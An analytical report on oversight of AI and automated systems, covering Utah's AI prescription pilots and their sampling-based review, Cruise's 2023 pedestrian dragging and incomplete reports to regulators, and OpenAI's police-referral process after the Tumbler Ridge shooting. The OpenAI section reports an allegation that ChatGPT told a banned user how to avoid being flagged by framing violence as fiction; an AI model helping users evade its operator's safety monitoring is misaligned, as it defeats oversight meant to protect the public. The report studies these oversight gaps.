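Utah lets a few companies use AI to prescribe medicines. It plans to check the systems' decisions less closely as their record grows, much as the NRC inspected reactor operators less often if it rated them well. Since January 2026, Doctronic, a health technology company, has run a system that renews prescriptions doctors have written. Nolla Health, a New York start-up, began offering first prescriptions for acne on 5 October 2026. A state office set up to try out AI can stop either system at any time, but the board of doctors that advises the state on medical licences cannot.

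### What the state waives

Utah's legislature created the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy (the AI office) in 2024. The AI office can sign an agreement that relaxes particular state rules for one company, initially for up to 12 months. According to the office's *Frequently Asked Questions*, the agency that regulates the field must also sign. For medicine, this is usually the Division of Professional Licensing, which licenses and disciplines doctors.

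The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) sets out Doctronic's terms. Despite its title, the parties signed it in October 2025. The main concession is that the Division will not pursue Doctronic for unlicensed practice when its AI authorises a renewal, or discipline a doctor merely for being the named prescriber on a renewal that the AI handled. The AI office tells the public that the licensing standards for the responsible doctors are "untouched", which is hard to reconcile with this protection from discipline. Patients can still sue, and every law that the agreement does not expressly waive still applies.

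To renew a prescription, a patient proves their identity and photographs the pill bottle or label. The software looks for a more recent prescription in Surescripts, an electronic prescription network. It then asks about side effects, allergies, other drugs and changes in the patient's health, and either renews the prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days or passes the case to a doctor. It may renew only about 190 listed drugs, none of them controlled substances, and it may not change a dose.

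Nolla's system also makes the diagnosis. HealthDay's *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor’s Visit In One State* (2026) reports that patients scan their faces and fill in a medical history, and the software scores the acne and picks a treatment from eight creams and gels. The state excludes minors, pregnant patients and severe cases.

The AI office relies on what the companies report. Doctronic's monthly reports must cover renewals granted and refused, how often doctors agreed with the AI, complaints, and a random sample of cases with names removed. Doctronic must also report any harm it learns of, but its agreement sets no deadline for doing so. The rules for Nolla are stricter. It must report a severe adverse event within 24 hours, and a doctor must then go back to approving every prescription.

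Either the AI office or Doctronic may end the Doctronic agreement at any time for any reason. The Division has no such right, but it can resume enforcing its rules if Doctronic breaks the terms.

### How the review loosens

Both companies start with doctors approving every decision and end with doctors checking a sample.

| Kind of review | Doctronic, as signed | Nolla |
|---|---|---|
| Doctors approve each prescription before it goes out | First 250 patients | First 100 patients |
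| Doctors review every prescription afterwards | Next 1,000 patients | Next 400 patients |
| Doctors review a sample | 5–10% a month | At least 10% a month |

Two Utah doctors must approve each of Nolla's early prescriptions. For the final stage, the AI office and HealthDay describe a monthly sample, while *Utah First to Launch Acne A.I. Prescriptions*, a report by local radio station 890 KDXU, describes a weekly one.

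To advance, a company must meet performance requirements as well as patient numbers. Before doctors stop approving Nolla's prescriptions in advance, they must have agreed with the AI at least 95% of the time, and the software must never have missed a "hard stop", such as a pregnancy, that should have blocked a prescription.

Doctronic's original threshold of 250 renewals was weak for a different reason. It covered some 190 drugs, so it averaged little more than one renewal per drug. The AI office has since required 250 renewals for each group of drugs. It also removed flecainide (which treats irregular heartbeats) and butalbital (a headache medicine) from the list.

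### What a sample can detect

If one prescription in 200 is wrong, a random sample of *n* prescriptions includes at least one of the wrong ones with probability 1 − 0.995ⁿ.

| Prescriptions checked | Chance that at least one is wrong |
|---|---|
| 10 | 5% |
| 50 | 22% |
| 100 | 39% |
| 250 | 71% |
| 500 | 92% |
| 600 | 95% |

If Nolla treated 100 patients a week and a doctor checked ten of them, most weekly samples would contain no errors. The chance that the doctor had seen at least one error would pass 50% after 14 weeks and reach 95% after 60 weeks, when the one-year pilot would already be over. Checking 10% of each month's patients once a month would take just as long, because only the total number of checks matters.

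If the system saw 6,000 patients a week and issued 30 wrong prescriptions, a 10% sample would contain at least one of them in 95% of weeks. But the doctor reviewing the sample would see only about three of the 30 that went out each week.

The earlier stages are more informative because doctors look at everything. Even so, if the error rate were 1 in 200, the first 100 patients would include no errors 61% of the time, and the first 500 would include none 8% of the time. Finding no errors in the first 500 patients would be encouraging but would not rule out that rate.

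These figures assume that the doctor recognises every error, which is optimistic. The doctor and the software both depend heavily on what the patient reports. In May, the licensing board's chair, Alan Smith, warned that patients may leave out parts of their medical history, according to the Utah Medical Board's *Meeting Minutes* (2026). If a patient taking a blood thinner forgets to mention an ulcer, the software and the reviewing doctor may both miss the danger. A larger sample would not fix this common-cause failure.

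In its *Policy Memorandum* (2026), the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy considered whether to make access to the patient's existing health records a condition of Doctronic's pilot. The office later listed better record requirements among its improvements.

### Published agreement rates

Most of the published figures come from the companies. Doctronic's proposal to the state cites a study of 500 urgent-care telehealth visits that compared its AI with board-certified clinicians. The AI's leading diagnosis matched the clinician's in 81% of cases, and its treatment plan matched in 99.2%. Doctronic's chief executive, Matt Pavelle, co-wrote the study. The study is also a poor guide to renewals because it tested how the AI handled urgent complaints and did not test whether it identifies patients who should stop taking a drug they have used for years.

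About three months after the launch, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy posted an update on its page about the *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*. Nobody had reported a serious safety incident. Doctronic had analysed the cases in which its AI and the doctors disagreed, and rated none above "minor-to-moderate risk". An outside team had found possible weaknesses when users deliberately tried to manipulate the system. The office did not yet have robust evidence of benefits.

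The State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, a later slide presentation to the licensing board, reported that doctors agreed with the AI as often as they agreed with each other. It gave no percentages, so readers cannot tell whether doctors agree with each other often enough for this to be reassuring. The slides also listed outside validation of Doctronic's data as an enhancement to the pilot, which suggests the office had relied on the company's own numbers until then.

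Nolla claims more than 96% agreement with doctors in internal tests, according to NDTV Profit's *AI Is Now Writing Prescriptions For Acne In This US State*. Nolla's chief medical adviser mentioned more than 10,000 test cases in KSL's *Utah pilot lets artificial intelligence prescribe acne treatments*. Neither article explains who chose the cases or whether the doctors saw the AI's answer before giving their own. A disagreement is not necessarily an error, but with a 4% disagreement rate, the AI could easily be wrong in 1 of every 200 cases.

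### The licensing board's call for a suspension

On 20 April 2026 the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) wrote to the AI office that the board had learned of the Doctronic agreement only once the system was live. The board dated the agreement to 6 January, but the state had signed it in October, so officials had more than ten weeks to tell the board. Doctronic's proposal had promised the board the pilot's performance results.

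Eleven of the board's fourteen members signed the letter. They argued that every refill requires a new clinical judgement, because a patient may have developed side effects or started another drug. They strongly recommended suspending the programme immediately.

The state refused the next day. The heads of the AI office and the Division replied in the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation* (2026) that several medical professionals had vetted the pilot and that a doctor was still approving every renewal. They called the board's role advisory and reserved for the AI office the "absolute authority to modify or cancel the pilot". They also objected that the members had written their letter outside a public meeting, contrary to the intent of Utah's open meetings law.

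The board answered the procedural objection on 21 May by unanimously ratifying the letter in public, with two members who had not signed it present. The officials were right that a doctor who approves every renewal can catch the AI's mistakes, but this main defence did not address the board's worry about what would happen once doctors stopped approving each one.

The board's protest brought it more influence. The 18 June entry in the Utah Medical Board's *Meeting Minutes* (2026) records a discussion of a possible working group. The board has since set one up, and it now meets the AI office regularly to discuss proposals. HealthDay, citing the *Los Angeles Times*, reports that Nolla met the board before the state approved its pilot and that a physician chosen by the board will oversee the prescription reviews. The board can therefore see more of Nolla's system than it could of Doctronic's,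 but it has no power to stop either.

### Pharmacists, insurers and the FDA

Doctronic must label its renewals so that pharmacists know they came from an AI. A pharmacist with doubts can send a renewal to a doctor, but the doctor works with Doctronic. Pharmacists may still notice things that the company's doctors cannot. A comment in the pharmacy magazine Drug Topics (2026) pointed out that a pharmacist, unlike Doctronic's AI, can measure the blood pressure of somebody renewing the blood pressure drug lisinopril.

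The AI office requires companies to carry malpractice insurance that covers AI or to insure themselves. An insurer could demand safeguards or charge more for a risky system, as reactor insurers do when they rely on INPO's standards. But a company that insures itself has no outside insurer to impose these terms.

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices, which can include software. Penn LDI, a health policy institute at the University of Pennsylvania, argues that Doctronic's system meets the definition of a device in FDA guidance. Utah and Doctronic maintain that authority to prescribe is part of medical practice, which states regulate. Both could be right, since a state can decide who may prescribe while the FDA decides whether the software is safe to market.

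The FDA has not publicly settled the question. The agency says it has authorised no AI chatbot but intends to take a restrained approach, according to The Insider's *В штате США Юта ИИ будет выписывать рецепты без надзора человека*, a Russian-language article based on Associated Press reporting. Utah has not settled it either. The AI office maintains that its pilots do not interfere with the FDA's jurisdiction, and Doctronic's agreement leaves the company to obtain any federal permits it needs.

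The state and federal governments may therefore both have authority over the software, but only the state is visibly using it. If Utah assumes that the FDA would step in over a dangerous device, and the FDA assumes that Utah is supervising a medical practice, there is a gap in oversight. One long-term model in the AI office's slides would divide the work explicitly. The FDA would evaluate the AI's training, the state would monitor the AI during a "digital residency" like a young doctor's, and the Division would enforce the rules after that.

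### Whether doctors should check less as volume grows

One argument for loosening review is the shortage of doctors. According to Doctronic's proposal, all but five of Utah's counties have too few primary care physicians in at least some areas. Nolla puts the average wait for a dermatologist at 61 days. If a doctor must approve every prescription indefinitely, the AI saves doctors much less time. Patients also suffer when they run out of medicine. The standard set by human clinicians may also be lower than the board's letter implies, since Doctronic claims that they often renew prescriptions without any contact with the patient.

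Sampling also becomes more informative as the number of prescriptions grows, because reviewing ten percent of a large number gives a far better estimate of the error rate than reviewing all of the first hundred.

Opponents reply that the sample protects few of the patients outside it. Public Citizen (2026), a consumer advocacy group, warned the AI office that human review in such pilots becomes episodic rather than continuous. In PYMNTS's *States Move to License AI Doctors as the FDA Steps Back*, Smith points out that Doctronic's list includes blood thinners, which can become dangerous if a patient develops internal bleeding. He says that when he sees patients after six months, their medical situation has often changed.

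The case for loosening oversight is stronger for acne creams than for blood thinners. Nolla's chief executive says the most likely side effects of its treatments are redness, dryness and peeling, so an undetected error rate of 1 in 200 might be tolerable while doctors gather more data. The same rate among patients on blood thinners could kill someone before a review of 10% of cases found the first mistake. Doctronic sensibly sets separate thresholds for each group of drugs, but if the error rate were 1 in 200, a review of 250 renewals would still have about a 29% chance of finding no errors. For the riskier drugs, the AI office could require a minimum number of checks as well as a percentage, so that doctors still review enough cases in slow months.

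## Robotaxis in San Francisco under state and federal regulators

Utah gave one office the power to stop an AI prescriber, but California divides power over driverless taxis between two state agencies. Two federal agencies investigate the cars' crashes and faults. On 2 October 2023, a driverless taxi belonging to Cruise, a company majority-owned by General Motors (GM), ran over a woman in San Francisco and dragged her about 20 feet. Cruise's leaders knew about the dragging by the next morning, but the agency that had licensed the car to drive learned of it later, from another agency.

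### Who may license, recall or stop a driverless taxi

The California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) decides whether a company may run driverless cars on public roads. It issues one permit for testing and another for deployment, and can suspend either immediately if it considers the cars unsafe. Under the DMV's *Order of Suspension* (2023) against Cruise, the company had five days to request a hearing, which the DMV would hold within 21 days of the request. The suspension stayed in force in the meantime.

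The California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC) licenses the taxi service. A company needs permits from both the CPUC and the Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) to carry passengers, so either agency can shut the service down. CPUC's *Joint Assigned Commissioner's and Assigned Administrative Law Judge's Ruling* (2023) explains that a DMV suspension automatically suspends the company's authority to carry passengers. If the DMV later restores its permit, the CPUC can still suspend or revoke its own. It can instead fine a company up to $7,500 a day. The CPUC relies partly on the DMV for information, because companies must send the CPUC a copy of every report the DMV requires.

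The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), a federal agency, handles safety defects and recalls but does not license taxi services. Since 2021 it has required companies to report certain crashes involving automated cars. For a crash like Cruise's, it expects a report within a day and updates after 10 and 30 days. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates accidents and recommends changes but cannot order anyone to make them.

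The company can act fastest. It has the car's camera recordings, and its remote staff can talk to people at the scene through the car. It can also take its whole fleet off the road without asking anybody.

San Francisco's police and firefighters are often the first officials to deal with robotaxis, but the city had little power over the cars in 2023. The police could impound a car after a crash, but no city official could suspend a robotaxi company. The police also could not ticket a robotaxi, because state law required them to cite a licensed person, as the Los Angeles Times' *Robotaxis that violate California rules of the road will soon be ticketed* (2026) explains.

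The city could only petition the state. In August 2023 the CPUC's *Resolution Approving Authorization for Cruise LLC's Expanded Service* (2023) let Cruise expand its driverless service, and San Francisco applied for a rehearing. According to the application, published by the county's transportation authority (SFCTA, 2023), driverless cars had driven over fire hoses, interfered with emergency scenes and otherwise impeded first responders more than 50 times by 7 August, yet the CPUC had set no conditions to deal with this.

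### The crash

The fullest account is a report that Cruise commissioned from the law firm Quinn Emanuel and filed with the CPUC (Cruise, 2024). The lawyers collected more than 205,000 documents and interviewed 88 current or former employees and contractors, but no regulators. Cruise also hired Exponent, an engineering firm, to analyse the car's behaviour.

At 9:29 p.m. a woman was crossing 5th Street at Market Street against a red signal when a human-driven Nissan hit her at about 22 mph. The collision threw her into the next lane, in front of a Cruise car with no passengers. The Cruise car hit her at 18.6 mph, 2.9 seconds after the Nissan did. The Nissan's driver fled. Exponent concluded that the Cruise car might not have been able to avoid her, and that a reasonable human driver probably could not have either.

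The dragging resulted from the Cruise car's own errors. Just before the impact, its laser sensors could detect only the woman's raised leg, so the software placed her beside the car and recorded a side collision. It then looked for a place to stop in the outermost lane. After a frontal collision, it would have made an emergency stop and stayed there. The car was already in the outermost lane, but an error in its map kept the software from accepting the spot.

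The car paused for less than a tenth of a second and drove on with the woman underneath, reaching 7.7 mph. It stopped after about 20 feet because one rear wheel was turning differently from the others, which the software treated as a malfunction. Otherwise, it could have continued for up to 100 feet. Exponent thought an attentive human driver would have noticed the impact and not driven on without checking.

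### What Cruise knew by morning

Contractors working for Cruise reached the scene within about 15 minutes. One saw blood two or three car lengths from where the car had stopped, and photographed the trail. Remote staff in Arizona had been connected to the car, and one later recalled that you could "see and hear the bumps". Cruise did not interview them until 10 October.

The police could have impounded the car that night, but they let Cruise take it back to its own building in exchange for a copy of a 14-second video, which ended before the dragging. Cruise then had sole control of the car and its data.

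Early news reports blamed Cruise and left out the Nissan, and Cruise's executives concentrated on correcting those reports. The communications staff drafted a statement, before they knew about the dragging, that the Cruise car had stopped immediately after hitting the woman. At 3:45 a.m. Matt Wood, Cruise's director of systems integrity, worked out from remote-assistance data that the car had moved again with her underneath. He posted this in a chat channel with 77 employees.

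A 45-second, nine-camera video of the dragging was available at 2:14 a.m., but Cruise's system did not notify anyone until 6:28. More than 100 employees knew about the dragging before the first meeting with officials. Senior leaders discussed correcting the public statement and decided against it, and the communications staff kept giving reporters the false version into the afternoon.

At 12:40 p.m. Cruise's engineers asked whether to ground the fleet until they had a fix. Kyle Vogt, the chief executive, and Gil West, the chief operating officer, decided that the evidence did not justify doing so. Vogt called the crash an "edge case". Cruise knew more than any other overseer and could have stopped the cars immediately, but its driverless taxis stayed on California's roads for another three weeks.

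### What each agency saw on 3 October

Cruise planned for Wood to play the full video at the briefings and for the team to answer questions. It did not plan to mention the dragging unless somebody asked.

| Time | Audience | What Cruise showed or told them |
|---|---|---|
| 9:05 or 10:05 a.m. (the law firm gives both) | Mayor's office | The full video, twice, over a poor connection |
| 10:30 a.m. | NHTSA | A video that kept freezing and cut out before the dragging |
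| 11:30 a.m. | DMV and California Highway Patrol | A video whose length is in dispute |
| About 12:30 p.m. | CPUC | An account by telephone, without the dragging |
| 1:40 p.m. | NHTSA | A copy of the full video |
| 2:37 p.m. | NHTSA | A written report that left out the dragging |
| 3:30 p.m. | City transport agency, police and fire department | The full video, several times, without technical trouble |

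Before the NHTSA meeting, Cruise's deputy general counsel told colleagues that the car's second movement was the "biggest issue candidly", and they prepared an answer about it. When the video failed and NHTSA's staff did not ask about the movement, nobody gave the answer. However, NHTSA had requested a copy of the video before the meeting and received it that afternoon.

The DMV maintains that the video it saw ended when the car first stopped. All but one of the Cruise employees at the meeting told Quinn Emanuel that Wood had played the full version, and a forensic check of his computer was inconclusive. The lawyers concluded that Wood had probably played or tried to play the full video, but that the bad connection had probably kept the DMV from seeing the end. Nobody at Cruise claims to have told the DMV about the dragging, and two interviewees had heard that a colleague was relieved afterwards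 that the DMV had not noticed it.

The CPUC's account also conflicts with Cruise's. In her sworn *Declaration of Ashlyn Kong in Support of Order to Show Cause* (2023), Kong, a CPUC analyst, recalled that Cruise's representative said the car had stopped immediately and did not offer any video. The representative told Quinn Emanuel that he did offer it, and a colleague's note from 10 October, before the dispute began, supports him. In both accounts, the CPUC did not hear about the dragging.

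Only the city officials saw the video clearly. A fire department official asked whether the car had stopped and then moved again, and asked to see the video a second time. Another official asked whether the car was moving with the woman underneath, and Cruise confirmed that it was. San Francisco therefore knew the most important fact within 18 hours of the crash, but it could not suspend Cruise.

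### How the dragging came to light

Aaron Peskin, the president of San Francisco's Board of Supervisors, told a *Forbes* reporter about the dragging, and the magazine published the story on 6 October. On 10 October the DMV asked Cruise for footage from all nine cameras. According to Kong, DMV staff mentioned to the CPUC the next day that they wanted a longer video than the one they had seen.

The DMV's suspension order attributes its discovery to a discussion with "another government agency", which it does not name. *What to Know*, a web page by the law firm JNY Law, identifies the agency as NHTSA. This is plausible because NHTSA had held the full video since 3 October, but the city's agencies also knew.

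Cruise was slow to give the DMV the video it wanted. On 13 October it showed the DMV a nine-minute compilation from six cameras that left out the low front views, which showed the impact and the second movement most clearly. DMV officials insisted on the 45-second version, and Cruise uploaded it that day. On 16 October NHTSA opened an investigation into the crash and three other incidents involving pedestrians, and DMV and Highway Patrol officials accused Cruise of misleading them. The CPUC received the video on 19 October, two weeks after requesting it. In its written answers to the CPUC, Cruise said that the car had pulled over but did not mention that it had dragged anyone.

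On 24 October the DMV suspended Cruise's permits, effective immediately, on the grounds that its cars were unsafe and that the company had misrepresented information about their safety. California DMV's *DMV Statement on Cruise LLC Suspension* (2023) set no end date for the suspension. The DMV has authority only in California, but within three days Cruise decided to pause its driverless cars everywhere. In November it recalled 950 driving systems to change how they responded to a collision.

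### One video for every regulator

The mayor's office, NHTSA and the DMV all depended on one company's recording, which the same employee played for each of them from his home computer. His internet connection and his colleagues' decision to wait for questions affected all three briefings, making this a common-cause failure. Briefing a fourth agency over the same connection would have added little protection.

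The briefings did not include other evidence that the car had moved. The contractor had photographs of the blood trail, and the remote staff had watched the car move. Bystanders had posted videos that showed where it stopped. An engineer pointed out to colleagues that morning that outsiders could compare those videos with footage from before the impact and deduce that the car had moved.

Cruise also wrote the written reports, so they did not provide a separate check. It left the NHTSA reports to a paralegal, who did not know about the dragging when he wrote the first one. NHTSA required a description of events before, during and after the crash. The ten-day report repeated the first account, with a note that there was nothing new. Only the final report, which Cruise filed on 3 November after GM pressed for a fuller account, mentioned the dragging.

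Cruise sent the DMV an insurance form but no written description of the crash. It understood the DMV's rules to require a description only for cars on a testing permit, and this car had a deployment permit. On that reading, a company had to tell the DMV less about a crash once its cars moved from testing to deployment. The CPUC was supposed to receive copies of the DMV's reports, so the gap affected both agencies.

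Having several overseers helped in the end because Cruise had given them different amounts of information. NHTSA had the video file, the city had seen the whole video, and the DMV and the CPUC could learn what they lacked by talking to other agencies. If the connection had also failed at the city's meeting and NHTSA had not requested a copy, the agencies would have compared similar incomplete accounts and found no contradiction. NHTSA's request was probably the most useful step any regulator took that day. But the agencies shared what they knew through ordinary conversations, and the DMV did not request the missing footage until a week after NHTSA had received it.

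### The penalties and the question of intent

In June 2024 the CPUC approved a $112,500 penalty against Cruise, or $7,500 for each of the 15 days the company had withheld information, Claims Journal (2024) reported. Cruise had first offered $75,000. In a settlement with NHTSA that September, Cruise paid $1.5 million, submitted a plan to improve its reporting and accepted at least two years of closer oversight, including quarterly meetings and reports on its mileage, software updates and traffic violations.

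Cruise also agreed in November 2024 to pay a $500,000 criminal fine, according to the U.S. Attorney's Office (*Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation*). Prosecutors agreed to defer the case for three years while Cruise carried out a compliance programme. The three payments came to about $2.1 million. The injured woman received $8 million, according to SFist's *Cruise Fined $112,500 by CPUC Over Pedestrian-Dragging Incident* (2024). The suspension hurt Cruise much more than the fines did. In December 2023, Cruise announced it would cut 24% of its workforce, and GM stopped funding its robotaxi business a year later.

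Quinn Emanuel found no proof that employees had intended to mislead regulators. It argued that Cruise was unlikely to have tried to hide from the DMV a video that it sent to NHTSA the same day. This argument is reasonable for the briefings but does not explain the written report. Cruise later accepted responsibility for that report on a charge of giving NHTSA a false record with intent to impede, obstruct or influence its investigation.

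The law firm's review was also limited. Smith (2024), in *On Cruise's Crash (and Quinn's Report)*, noted that the firm's clients included both Cruise and GM, and that its report did not cover GM's internal discussions. Exponent relied on data from Cruise and could not guarantee that they were complete. According to SFist, state regulators rejected calls for an independent investigation. Much of the public record of the crash therefore still depends on evidence Cruise supplied.

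### Waymo's school buses and the 2025 power cut

Waymo, owned by Google's parent company Alphabet, now runs California's largest robotaxi service. Its recent problems have given regulators more evidence from outside the company.

NHTSA opened an investigation in October 2025 after a Waymo car in Atlanta drove past a school bus that had stopped for children. The school district in Austin, Texas, reported about 20 similar violations. Its buses had cameras, so it did not need Waymo's recordings to prove them. The district asked Waymo to stay off the roads while buses were picking up and dropping off children, but Waymo refused.

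Waymo filed a recall with NHTSA in December 2025. A robotaxi recall can be just a software update, during which the cars may keep carrying passengers. The Austin school district had reported further violations even after Waymo updated its software, and the NTSB opened its own investigation in January 2026. Like San Francisco in 2023, the district could identify the problem but had no power to stop the cars.

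On 20 December 2025 a power cut knocked out traffic lights across a large part of San Francisco. Waymo cars stalled and blocked intersections, and the company paused its service. It later explained that its cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but sometimes send remote staff a request to confirm that they can proceed. So many requests arrived at once that the staff fell behind. Human confirmation can be a useful safeguard when a single car needs help, but here one event caused a large part of the fleet to need it at the same time.

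### California's new rules

The DMV adopted new regulations in April 2026, partly to carry out a 2024 state law. Since 1 July, police officers have been able to send a manufacturer a "notice of autonomous vehicle noncompliance" when they see its driverless car break a traffic law. The company must respond within 72 hours (Covington, *California's New AV Rules Open Door to Heavy-Duty Deployment*, 2026). The DMV reviews the violation and may restrict, suspend or revoke the permit if the company cannot fix the problem.

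Local emergency officials can now order cars to leave or avoid an area by sending the company an electronic boundary, according to the California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit*. Companies have two minutes to move their cars out, Jacobs reports in *California just gave police a way to ticket Waymo and other robotaxis*. They must also answer calls from first responders within 30 seconds and, according to the trucking site CDLLife, give first responders access to manual controls.

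| Who may act | What they may do | How fast |
|---|---|---|
| Police and firefighters | Call the company about a car | Answer within 30 seconds |
| Local emergency officials | Clear cars from an emergency area | Cars out within two minutes |
| Police | Send a notice of a traffic violation | Company responds within 72 hours |
| DMV | Limit fleet size, location, speed or driving in bad weather | When public safety requires it |
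| DMV | Suspend a permit | Immediately, if the risk is unreasonable |

The emergency instructions give San Francisco a right to intervene directly that it lacked in 2023, but only in a particular area and for a limited time. The city still cannot suspend a company. The police notices matter mainly as information for the DMV, because they record bad driving independently of the company. However, an officer has to see the violation, so the notices are more likely to record illegal turns than a software fault like the one that caused the dragging.

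Meeting the two-minute limit also depends on the company's remote systems. If hundreds of cars need help at once, as they did during the power cut, the company may miss the deadline even if the instruction is clear. Firefighters can use manual controls instead, but someone has to reach each car. CBS News' *Driverless cars in California can now get traffic tickets* reports that a bill from State Senator Dave Cortese would limit how many cars one remote operator may monitor. This would address the shortage of human attention more directly than a faster deadline would.

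On 17 November 2026, the DMV again used its own powers, banning Waymo's driverless cars from state freeways and calling them an "imminent hazard" (Kelety, 2026, *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways*). Waymo linked the order to its cars' encounters with construction zones on Highway 101 (KTVU, 2026, *Waymo ordered to stop driving on California freeways due to 'imminent hazard'*).

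The ban applied only to freeways, whereas the 2023 order ended all of Cruise's driverless service in California. Narrower orders disrupt the company and its passengers less, so a regulator may be willing to issue them on weaker evidence. The NRC had a harder choice at Davis-Besse because inspecting the reactor meant shutting it down completely.

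## ChatGPT conversations and the decision to call the police

When somebody tells a chatbot about shooting people, the company and the state have different powers, whereas a robotaxi company and its regulator can each take a car off the road. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, can read the conversation and close the account, but it cannot search a house, take away a gun or detain anyone. The police can, but they normally don't know about the conversation unless OpenAI tells them. In June 2025 OpenAI closed the account of Jesse Van Rootselaar, who lived in Tumbler Ridge, a small town in British Columbia, and did not tell the police. On 10 February 2026 Van Rootselaar, aged 18, killed her mother, her half-brother and six people at the local secondary school, and then herself. The Government of British Columbia (2026) counted another 27 people wounded.

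### From an automated flag to a police report

OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) sets out how a conversation can reach the police:

1. Software scans messages and account behaviour for signs of violence or other misuse.
2. A trained reviewer reads the flagged messages in context. The reviewer can dismiss the case, find a breach of OpenAI's rules or pass it on for closer review.
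3. If the breach is serious enough, OpenAI bans the account. It may also ban the user's other accounts and try to stop new ones. The user can appeal.
4. Investigators examine the few cases that suggest serious harm in the real world, using structured criteria. Mental health and behavioural experts help with difficult ones.
5. OpenAI notifies the police if it finds an "imminent and credible risk of harm to others".

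OpenAI needs only evidence that a user broke the rules to ban them, but it must predict what the user will do when deciding whether to report them to the police. It can therefore ban someone it considers too dangerous to use ChatGPT without judging them dangerous enough to report. A ban also stops OpenAI from monitoring the user, who may move to another chatbot or return under an account that OpenAI fails to recognise.

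### What OpenAI and the police each knew

Van Rootselaar described scenarios involving gun violence to ChatGPT over several days in June 2025, according to The Wall Street Journal's *OpenAI Employees Raised Alarms About Canada Shooting Suspect Months Ago* (2026). OpenAI's software flagged the messages, and about a dozen employees debated what to do. Some saw the messages as a possible sign of real violence and urged the company's leaders to alert Canadian police, but the leaders decided against it. OpenAI banned the account but concluded that her activity did not meet its threshold for a referral to police, which was a credible and imminent risk of serious physical harm to others.

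According to Narcity's *B.C. attorney general seeks Criminal Code change*, Mother Jones later reported that OpenAI had banned the account over talk of attacking a famous shopping mall. If that is right, Van Rootselaar had named a target, though not the one she attacked.

OpenAI and the plaintiffs suing it dispute who made the decision. *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* (Bond, 2026) describes complaints alleging that OpenAI's investigators found a credible threat to real people and recommended telling the police, but that the global affairs team, which handles public relations and is led by Chris Lehane, overruled them. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, called it "absolutely false" that Lehane was involved and said the investigators report to Kwon. No court has ruled on this. Even in the Journal's account, some of the employees who discussed the messages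 wanted to call the police, and their superiors did not.

The Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP), the national force, knew about Van Rootselaar for other reasons. Officers had visited her home several times over mental health concerns and temporarily removed guns from it, the Journal reported. She had also built a Roblox game that simulated a mass shooting, but it is unclear whether the police had seen it before the attack.

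The police knew about a troubled teenager in a home that had contained guns, and OpenAI knew about a user who kept writing about shootings. A report from OpenAI in June 2025 would have let the police connect the two. It might not have prevented the attack, since the attack was eight months away and the police had already intervened at the house.

After the ban, Van Rootselaar used a second ChatGPT account, which OpenAI discovered only after the authorities released her name. Mother Jones reported that ChatGPT told her she could avoid being flagged again by presenting violence as fiction. If that is accurate, ChatGPT helped a banned user get around OpenAI's monitoring.

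OpenAI was also unprepared to contact the police quickly. On 11 February, in a meeting arranged weeks earlier, its staff met a provincial official about possibly opening an office in Canada. The next day they asked the province how to reach the RCMP. The province says OpenAI never told it that the company might have evidence about the shootings, according to Global News.

### What Canada demanded and what OpenAI changed

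Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, summoned OpenAI's executives to Ottawa on 24 February. BetaKit's *OpenAI connection to Tumbler Ridge tragedy* reported that the ministers came away disappointed and that the justice minister threatened legislation. On 26 February, O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice-president of global policy, wrote to Solomon promising direct contacts with Canadian police and better detection of banned users who return.

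O'Leary also disclosed in the letter that OpenAI had loosened its criteria for calling the police. The threshold was still an imminent and credible risk, but a case could now meet it even if the user had not discussed the target, means and timing of an attack. Under the new criteria, O'Leary wrote, OpenAI would have reported the account it banned in June. Sam Altman, the chief executive, apologised to the town in April for not alerting the authorities.

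OpenAI had started refining the criteria with outside experts "several months" before the letter, and therefore before the shooting. If it had applied the looser criteria to accounts it had already banned, it might have reported Van Rootselaar in time. Solomon asked for such a review in March and said Altman had agreed. An OpenAI spokesperson did not specifically confirm this to BetaKit, but in September Solomon's office said the company had undertaken a review of past cases and was in direct contact with the RCMP's cybercrime centre.

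The Canadian AI Safety Institute, a government body, gained access to all of OpenAI's protocols in April, according to CityNews' *Minister says AI safety institute now looking at OpenAI protocols* (2026). The government can therefore examine the threshold for calling the police without reading everybody's conversations. But to judge whether the threshold works, the institute would also need to see cases that fell just below it. Its review was still under way in late September.

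### One real threat among 100,000 flagged users

OpenAI defends its high threshold for calling the police partly by arguing that needless reports do harm. It told CityNews that unannounced police visits can distress users and their families, and that reports raise privacy concerns (*Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT account banned in 2025 for references to violence*, 2026). Even a very accurate reviewer can produce many needless reports if real threats are rare.

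Suppose that one flagged user in 100,000 is planning an attack, and that a reviewer judges 99% of the attackers and 99% of the harmless users correctly. These are round numbers chosen for illustration. Among 10 million flagged users there are 100 attackers, and the reviewer refers 99 of them to the police. But the reviewer also refers 1% of the 9,999,900 harmless users, or about 100,000 people. The chance that a referred user is really planning an attack is

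(0.00001 × 0.99) / (0.00001 × 0.99 + 0.99999 × 0.01) ≈ 0.001,

or about one in 1,000. OpenAI could reduce the needless reports by adding a second reviewer or by setting a stricter threshold:

| Who decides | Attackers referred, out of 100 | Harmless users referred | Share of referrals that are real threats |
|---|---|---|---|
| One reviewer who is right 99% of the time | 99 | 100,000 | 0.1% |
| Two such reviewers, who must agree and err independently | 98 | 1,000 | 9% |
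| One strict reviewer, who refers half of attackers and 1 in 10,000 harmless users | 50 | 1,000 | 5% |

The stricter threshold spares 99,000 harmless people a police referral but misses 49 more attackers. A second reviewer could spare as many people while missing few additional attackers, but only if the two reviewers tended to make different mistakes. Both would read the same conversation, so a novelist's convincing murder plot could fool them both.

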